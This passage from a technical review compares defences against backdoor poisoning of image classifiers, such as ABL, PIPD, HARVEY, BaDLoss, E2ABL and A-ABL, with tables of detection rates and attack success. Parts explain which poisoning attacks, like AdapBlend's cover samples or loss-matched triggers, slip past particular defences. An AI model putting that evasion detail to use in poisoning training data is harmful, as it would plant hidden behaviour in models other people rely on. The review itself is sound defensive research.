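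Whether the poisoned images have correct labels may matter more. Xia and colleagues treat Refool as a clean-label attack, and CL and SIG, which are also clean-label attacks, caused several of the other large drops in accuracy. Unlearning a cat that the attacker has relabelled "aeroplane" moves the network towards the right answer, but unlearning a real aeroplane that carries a trigger moves it away from the right answer, even though the image was correctly isolated as poisoned. Unlearning clean-label samples doesn't always reduce accuracy much, however. Li and colleagues' network kept 89.0% accuracy after unlearning CL, about the same as on unpoisoned data.

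### Unlearning true poison too far

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of unlearning more directly by comparing two versions of it on the same images, which their own method had isolated. One was ABL's unlearning, and the other stopped unlearning an image once the network no longer assigned it to its label. Clean accuracy fell sharply as the ASR fell with ABL's version, but stayed high with the other. False positives and LGA cannot explain the difference, because both versions started from the same isolated set.

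The formula for the loss shows why unlearning can go too far. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the network can always raise the loss further. When training raises the loss on an image, the push on the score of its label is proportional to

1 − f_y(x),

where f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives that label. The push grows as unlearning succeeds. In ordinary training, the same quantity shrinks as the network learns the image.

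Lin and colleagues minimise f_y(x), the probability the network assigns to the example's label, instead of raising cross-entropy. The gradient is then proportional to f_y(x) × (1 − f_y(x)), which shrinks once the network has unlearned the example.

| Probability on the label | Push when raising cross-entropy | Push when lowering the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
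| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Under ABL, a poisoned image that no longer activates the backdoor therefore gets nearly the strongest possible push. ABL limits the damage with a low learning rate of 0.0001 and a short unlearning stage. That stage ranges from 5 epochs in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests to 20 in Xia and colleagues', which could account for some of the differences in accuracy.

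Unlearning poisoned graphs also lowers accuracy. Lin and colleagues unlearned varying shares of the poisoned graphs in the PROTEINS dataset. They had to unlearn more than 40% of them to remove the trigger's influence completely, and accuracy fell by over 15 points. They argue that a poisoned graph still contains a lot of useful structure, which the network forgets along with the trigger. When they ran ABL on the more accurate sets that their own method isolated, it removed the backdoor, but the model still lost a lot of accuracy.

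### Higher isolation rates

Li and colleagues tested isolation rates from 1% to 20% on CIFAR-10. Higher rates reduced the attack success rate but also lowered clean accuracy. They attribute the lower accuracy to unlearning more examples.

When 10% of the training images are poisoned, any isolation rate above 10% must include some clean images. At an isolation rate of 20%, the isolated set holds 10,000 images, at least half of them clean. At 5% or 10%, a perfect ranking would isolate no clean images, so any loss of accuracy means either that the ranking was wrong or that unlearning more of the true poison also damages the clean task. Li and colleagues did not report precision at these rates, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

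The formula for the net push against the trigger suggests that very high isolation rates also bring little benefit. With a perfect ranking at 10% poisoning, the push rises from 0.91 at 1% isolation to 1 at 10%, then falls to 0.5 at 20%, because half the unlearning then acts on clean images. A lower ASR at 20% could therefore partly reflect general damage to the network, which may respond less to the trigger because it recognises the target class less reliably.

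## Methods that correct a poor first isolation

ABL ranks the training examples by loss once, isolates a fixed share with the lowest loss, and never revises that selection. Several later methods use the low-loss examples only as a starting point, and others look for a sign of poisoning other than low loss. These methods differ mainly in how bad the first selection can be before they fail.

### Refining a small suspect set

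Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data (PIPD), the method of Chen and colleagues, addresses two weaknesses of a single selection. It misses poisoned images that keep a high loss, and it isolates many clean images by mistake. PIPD takes only the poisoned dataset as input and has six steps:

1. Train a network with LGA and rank the losses. The lowest 1% form the suspect set and the highest 20% form the clean set. On CIFAR-10, these are 500 and 10,000 images.
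2. Pass both sets through the network and record how strongly each image activates each channel. A channel is one of the feature detectors in a convolutional layer.
3. Score every channel by how far the suspect set exceeds the normal range of the clean set.
4. Keep the highest-scoring channels in each layer and add up every training image's activations in them.
5. Cluster these sums into two groups and treat the group with the high sums as poisoned.
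6. Add the other group to the clean set and return to step 2. The suspect set stays the same throughout.

The score in step 3 is

d = max over the suspect set − (mean + 3 × standard deviation over the clean set).

PIPD runs eight rounds by default. It then trains the network on the images classified as clean, and unlearns each isolated image only while the network still predicts that image's label.

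The clustering determines how many images to isolate, so the final selection does not depend on p. But clustering into two groups always produces two groups, even on a dataset with no poison. Chen and colleagues assume the defender already knows the data contains poison, and report no test on clean data.

In the PIPD paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, the method isolated every poisoned image and no clean ones under six of seven attacks, including the clean-label attacks SIG and CL. Under the seventh, Refool, its recall was 99.65% and its false positive rate was 0.42%, which gives a precision of about 93%. Across nine attacks, the final networks had an average attack success rate of 0.4%.

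The repetition is essential. The table shows the final ASR when PIPD stops after one, two or three rounds.

| Attack | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Blend | 98.7% | 50.5% | 0.7% |
| Trojan | 56.2% | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Dynamic | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to a falling false positive rate. At 20% poisoning, the first round isolated roughly 30% of the clean images, because a clean set made up of unusually hard images gives a poor estimate of normal activations. A larger clean set gives a better estimate and so a better choice of channels. But false positives alone do not explain why BadNets survived at 99.8%. The first round must also have missed poisoned images, or the unlearning must have been too weak. Chen and colleagues do not report recall by round, so the cause remains unclear.

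### How much of the suspect set can be clean

PIPD takes its suspect set from the loss ranking, so its value depends on how many errors in that set it can tolerate. To test this, Chen and colleagues built the 500-image suspect set by hand, varying the share of clean images from 20% to 80%. Each cell gives recall followed by the false positive rate, in per cent, at 5% poisoning.

| Attack | 20% clean | 40% clean | 60% clean | 80% clean |
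|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Blend | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Dynamic | 99.96 / 0 | 99.92 / 0 | 99.92 / 0 | 99.92 / 0 |
| Trojan | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.62 |
| A-Patch | 100 / 0 | 99.76 / 0.06 | 99.68 / 0.06 | 99.72 / 0.10 |

Recall stayed above 99.6% even when only 100 of the 500 suspects carried the trigger, largely because the channel score uses a maximum. If a channel responds strongly to the trigger, a single poisoned image can give that channel a high score, no matter how many of the other suspects are clean.

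The test is easier than the situation it simulates, because Chen and colleagues picked the clean images at random. ABL's mistakes are the clean images that the network fits most easily, and these may activate the channels for their own class unusually strongly. Since the clean set consists of the hardest images, PIPD could then pick channels that separate easy images from hard ones. The test also stops at 80%, so it doesn't cover a suspect set with no poison.

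PIPD seems to fail in that case. Guo and colleagues tested it at 5% and 0.3% poisoning. At 5%, it found 95% of the patch images and 91% of the images in a clean-label attack with a frequency-based trigger. ABL found 95% and 93%, so PIPD's only advantage was that it isolated fewer clean images. At 0.3%, ABL found about 2% of the patch images, while PIPD found none and isolated about 1,000 clean images. PIPD also found none of the AdapBlend images at either rate.

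AdapBlend's cover samples keep the losses of poisoned images high. This can corrupt both of PIPD's starting sets, because the suspect set lacks poisoned images and the supposedly clean 20% may contain them. Any poisoned image that enters the clean set stays there in later rounds.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the starting sets matter more than the channels. A-Patch is from the same family of attacks as AdapBlend, and PIPD found nearly all of A-Patch's images once the suspect set contained at least 100 of them. PIPD also stopped A-Patch with its own loss-based suspect set, leaving an ASR of 1.2%. However, the studies differ in training as well as in the attack. Chen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs before the ranking, ten times ABL's default.

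High poisoning rates cause only mild problems for PIPD. When Chen and colleagues raised the rate from 5% to 30%, its lowest recall among four attacks was 98.5% and its highest false positive rate was 1.3%, both for Trojan. At 30%, PIPD missed about 230 of the 15,000 Trojan images. They did not test rates below 5%, where the loss ranking most needs correction.

### Training a network to detect the backdoor

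HARVEY also starts by selecting low-loss samples, but it selects many more of them at first and retrains the network between selections. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a network can learn the backdoor more easily than the clean task, so a defender should train a network to recognise poison rather than clean data. HARVEY also needs only the poisoned dataset as input.

1. Train an ordinary network for 20 epochs, take the half of the data with the lowest loss as suspect, and discard the network.
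2. Train a new network on the suspect images for ten epochs, using LGA with γ = 0.01. Then unlearn the remaining images for one epoch, with a small weight and only where the network classifies them correctly.
3. Compute every image's loss with this network and split the dataset at a fixed threshold. Use the lower-loss half of the suspect side for the next round of training.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 rounds, keeping a copy of the first round's network.
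5. Apply the first network to the final suspect images and return those with a high loss to the clean data.
6. Discard the images that are still suspect and train a final network on the rest.

Each round strengthens the network's backdoor and makes the network worse at the clean task, which widens the loss gap. Step 5 corrects the side effect described earlier, that a strongly backdoored network also gives low losses to clean images of the target class.

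Without the unlearning in step 2, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 93% to between 81% and 88% across four attacks, and the ASR rose to as much as 8.1%. The early suspect sets still contain many clean images, so a network that only trains on them also learns part of the clean task and gives those images low losses.

HARVEY's average recall was 99.7% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with each of the two networks. On GTSRB, it was 99.3% with the small network and 100% with ResNet-18. The lowest single result was 97.3%, for WaNet on GTSRB with the small network. This left about 107 WaNet images in the training data, but the final ASR was only 0.9%, so the missed images were too few to implant the backdoor.

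Training with HARVEY takes longer than with ABL, but not prohibitively so. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger measured 0.95 hours for HARVEY, 0.56 for ABL and 0.52 for ordinary training.

### Why the bounded loss helps

HARVEY splits the data by reverse cross-entropy, the bounded variant of cross-entropy introduced earlier. The threshold is half the maximum loss, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5 on the image's label. Ordinary cross-entropy has no maximum, so it has no obvious midpoint at which to split.

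| Probability on the label | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 0.007 | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

The bounded loss is close to its maximum for every image to whose label the network assigns a very low probability, so these images fall in a narrow band. Their cross-entropy losses spread over a long range, and a threshold inside that range splits the clean data.

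This explains why HARVEY discarded too many clean images when Zhao and Wressnegger switched it to ordinary cross-entropy with a threshold of 5.0. That threshold treats an image as clean only if its label has a probability below 0.7%, so an image counts as poisoned even when the network gives its label a probability of only 5%. The two losses rank images identically, so a cross-entropy threshold of 0.69 would have given the same split as HARVEY's own loss. The experiment therefore shows the value of a sensible cut-off, not of a better ranking. HARVEY's loss still has a practical advantage, because a defender without labelled poison cannot tune a threshold.

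Other settings work over a narrower range. The default unlearning weight is 0.01, and at 0.015 or more, either clean accuracy fell or the split stopped working. The LGA threshold has a similarly narrow margin, as the earlier results for Dynamic and WaNet show.

### What HARVEY needs from the first half

The adaptive threshold lets HARVEY handle different poisoning rates without being given them. This table compares results for 10% and 20% poisoning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Each cell gives the final ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

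| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blend | Dynamic | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 / 93.3 | 0.6 / 93.4 | 0.8 / 93.1 | 1.2 / 93.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 / 92.1 | 0.1 / 89.6 | 1.6 / 91.2 | 0.5 / 89.6 |

HARVEY stopped all four attacks at both rates, though it lost more accuracy at 20%. Zhao and Wressnegger report that it also stops the attacks and preserves accuracy at rates below 10%, but they do not report recall for this comparison.

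HARVEY found 99% of the poison in the CL test on Tiny-ImageNet, where the poisoning rate was 0.5%, the lowest with a measured recall. This is encouraging, but the attack poisoned every image of its target class. In a dirty-label attack at the same rate, the poisoned images would come from many original classes and share the target label with clean images.

HARVEY can start from a much worse ranking than PIPD, because a poisoned image only has to be in the lower half of the losses, not in the lowest 1%. In the earlier example where the poisoned losses lie between the 10th and 30th percentiles of the clean ones, PIPD's suspect set would contain no poison and HARVEY's would contain all of it. However, the first selection can at most double the poisoning rate. At 0.3% poisoning, the next network would have to learn the trigger from a suspect set that is at most 0.6% poisoned.

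The method also amplifies an initial mistake. If cover samples push most of the poisoned images into the upper half, HARVEY trains its network to unlearn those the network assigns to the target class. This raises their losses further and makes them look cleaner in the next round. The same could happen to images carrying the slower-learned of two triggers. Zhao and Wressnegger tested neither AdapBlend nor several simultaneous backdoors, so these are predictions from the algorithm.

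### Comparing whole loss trajectories

BaDLoss, from Alex and colleagues, assumes only that poisoned images have unusually low or high losses over the course of training, not that networks learn them faster than clean images. However, the defender must supply 250 images known to be clean, which is 0.5% of CIFAR-10.

The known-clean images join the training set. A network trains for 30 epochs, and after each epoch the defender records the loss of every image. The method skips epochs in which the average training loss is more than twice its recent average, since such spikes would distort the comparison. Each image now has a trajectory, a list of its losses over time:

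s = (ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓ_T).

An image's anomaly score is the average Euclidean distance between its trajectory and the 50 most similar trajectories among the known-clean images. The defender removes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

The table shows the ASR after BaDLoss when each attack appears alone and when all appear together. The last row gives the drop in clean accuracy, averaged over the runs in the "alone" columns.

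| Attack | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Single pixel | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Noise blending | 1.7% | 6.2% | 67.3% | 10.3% |
| Pattern blending | 3.1% | 4.3% | 34.0% | 0.2% |
| Sinusoid | 19.9% | 33.5% | 60.7% | 1.8% |
| Narcissus | 0.7% | 7.8% | – | – |
| Frequency | 0.8% | 1.4% | 33.8% | 49.3% |
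| **Average** | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |
| **Accuracy lost, in points** | 6.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss stopped the slow-learning attacks that survived low-loss removal, which supports checking for samples learned unusually slowly as well as unusually fast. It also stopped Narcissus, which had only 25 poisoned images. It did not stop the sinusoid attack, whose poisoned images have correct labels. When that attack was used alone, its attack success rate (ASR) with BaDLoss was no lower than the 18.9% without a defence.

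GTSRB is the fairer test, because Alex and colleagues tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and applied them to GTSRB unchanged. On GTSRB, BaDLoss failed against four of the six attacks when each appeared alone, but did much better when the attacks appeared together. Alex and colleagues do not explain this reversal, which is a reason for caution about any single figure in the table.

BaDLoss succeeds partly because it removes so much data, about 20,000 images on CIFAR-10. At 1% poisoning, at most 500 of these can carry the trigger, so precision cannot exceed 2.5%. With all seven attacks, about 4,000 images carry a trigger and the limit is about 20%. The comparison with ABL is also uneven, because Alex and colleagues let the low-loss version remove only 15%. But the large cut alone cannot explain the low ASRs, because removing 40% at random would leave about 300 of 500 patch images and the same poisoning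 rate.

The drop in accuracy fits this account. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell less with all attacks present, when more of the discarded images were poisoned. BaDLoss also removes clean images that are unusually hard to learn, as well as easy ones, and the earlier results from ASD suggest that removing hard images reduces a network's accuracy more.

It misses poisoned images whose loss trajectories match those of clean images. Alex and colleagues note that an attacker could choose the trigger and poisoning rate to produce such a match. Their noise-blending attack is learned more slowly than clean data at low poisoning rates and faster at high ones, so its average loss should come close to the clean average at some rate in between. The shape of the trajectory could still reveal the poison, for instance if the poisoned losses stay high and then fall steeply. Alex and colleagues did not test an attack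 tuned this way.

### Tolerating an imperfect split

Two other methods are designed to limit the damage from a wrong first split. E2ABL, from Jiang and colleagues, uses a shallow second classifier to train on suspect images. This classifier first trains alone for two epochs. It then trains on the 20% of images whose loss in the shallow classifier falls most, while the main classifier trains on the other 80%. E2ABL updates the split after every epoch, so an early mistake can be corrected. The defender discards the shallow classifier at the end.

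The most suspicious 1% of the training images get new labels and go back to the main classifier for training. The shallow classifier's most common prediction on these images is taken as the target class, and the main classifier relabels each image with the most likely of the other classes. The new label was correct for 63% to 89% of the images in the dirty-label and feature-space attacks. It was always wrong for SIG and CL, because their original labels were correct, but even a wrong label breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

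E2ABL isolates its top 1% with a precision between 95.2% and 100% across nine attacks on CIFAR-10. Its final ASR averaged 5.8%, compared with 8.6% for ABL in the same study. Relabelling accounts for much of this result. When Jiang and colleagues trained the main classifier without the relabelled images, the ASR rose by 8.1 points on average.

The published figures for the main classifier's training data are inconsistent. For the Composite Backdoor Attack, which builds its trigger from ordinary image features, the reported recall of 91.6% implies that about 420 poisoned images ended up in the clean set, but the set's reported purity implies about 1,120. The method assumes a single target class and a poisoning rate below 20%, and every experiment used a rate of 10%.

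In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2024), Zhao and Wressnegger show that for BadNets on CIFAR-10, the gap in early loss is clear at 10% poisoning but gone at 1%. Their method, A-ABL, instead compares losses after adding an adversarial perturbation to each training image, a tiny change designed to make the network misclassify it. Clean images then get high losses, while BadNets images keep low ones even at 1% poisoning, because the trigger patch outweighs the perturbation.

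A-ABL uses this in three stages. It trains a network for 20 epochs, removes the images whose predictions stay the same when the image is slightly perturbed, and trains a new network on the rest, perturbing the images throughout (adversarial training). An automatic threshold sets the number removed. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, except for CL, which poisoned half the target class.

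| Attack | Poisoning rate after the split | ASR, split and ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training without the split | ASR, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 4.5% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Trojan | 0.06% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.4% |
| CL | 0.00% | 0.6% | 99.97% | 0.6% |
| Dynamic | 0.32% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Blend | 10.0% | 99.95% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 11.5% | 98.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

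Each stage compensates for the other's failures. The split removes nearly all the patch-based poison but does nothing against Blend and WaNet, because a small perturbation can disrupt their triggers. Adversarial training stops those two attacks for the same reason. Stopping Dynamic requires both stages. The split left only about 130 of its 5,000 poisoned images in the training data, but ordinary training on that data still produced a backdoor with an ASR of 99.9%.

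A-ABL reduces clean accuracy to an average of 82.9% on CIFAR-10, about 11 points below the undefended ResNet-18 in the HARVEY experiments. Adversarial training causes most of this loss but also makes the network more resistant to adversarial perturbations, so A-ABL makes more sense for a defender who wants protection against both backdoors and adversarial perturbations. At 1% poisoning, A-ABL kept the ASR of six attacks below 4.4%. At 20%, WaNet's ASR reached 14.3% and clean accuracy fell to 72.2%.

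### Small clean sets as a reference

Guo and colleagues also propose a defence, Prototype-Guided Robust Learning (PGRL), which needs ten known-clean images per class. It averages the internal features of each class's clean images into a prototype, then applies two checks. The first keeps an image for training only if its label matches the class of the nearest prototype. The second compares an image's features with those of the known-clean images of its class and gives distant images a negative weight, so that the network unlearns them.

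The two checks fail under opposite conditions. With cover samples, the network learns the poison slowly and still associates a cat relabelled as an aeroplane with other cats, so the label check catches it. Without cover samples, the network soon places the cat among the aeroplanes and the label check misses it, but the poisoned images then have distinct features, which the other check detects. Guo and colleagues report that combining the checks stops the patch, frequency and AdapBlend attacks at both 5% and 0.3% poisoning, while each check alone fails in at least one of these cases.

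The label check also pushes the network to assign similar numbers of images to each class, which suits CIFAR-10 better than a long-tailed dataset. Guo and colleagues suggest using the observed label frequencies instead when class sizes are very unequal, although the poison inflates the target class's frequency.

### What each method still needs

PIPD and HARVEY depend on the original loss gap to different degrees. PIPD needs some poisoned images among the lowest 1% of losses and a trigger that dominates some of the network's channels. HARVEY needs enough poisoned samples in the lower half of losses for a network to learn the trigger. E2ABL needs poisoned losses to fall quickly in a shallow classifier. BaDLoss and PGRL replace part of this requirement with known-clean data, and A-ABL replaces it with adversarial training, which lowers accuracy.

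The table sets the five methods with the most detailed results against the failure conditions.

| Method | Low poisoning rates | High poisoning rates | Several backdoors | Correct labels | Unequal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPD | Failed at 0.3% | Recall of at least 98.5% at 30% | Not tested | Recall of 100% on SIG and CL | Not tested |
| HARVEY | Recall of 99% at 0.5%, CL only | ASR below 2% at 20% | Not tested | Recall of at least 99% on CL | Recall of at least 97% on GTSRB |
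| BaDLoss | Stopped Narcissus at 0.05% | Not tested above about 10% | Average ASR of 8% to 10% | Weak against the sinusoid attack | Mixed on GTSRB |
| E2ABL | Not tested | Not tested above 10% | Not tested | ASR below 0.3% on SIG and CL on CIFAR-10, but 4.8% on SIG on GTSRB | Average ASR of 4.6% on GTSRB |
| A-ABL | ASR below 4.4% at 1% | ASR up to 14.3% at 20% | Not tested | ASR below 2% on CL | ASR below 3.3% on GTSRB |

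The GTSRB entries provide little evidence about the effect of class size, because none of these experiments varied the imbalance while holding the rest fixed. None of the five methods was tested on a trigger whose target class depends on the image. With ten target classes, such poison has higher losses than clean data, so PIPD would probably start from a suspect set without poison, and HARVEY could unlearn the images it is meant to find. BaDLoss could in principle detect the high losses if they differ enough from those of ordinary hard images.
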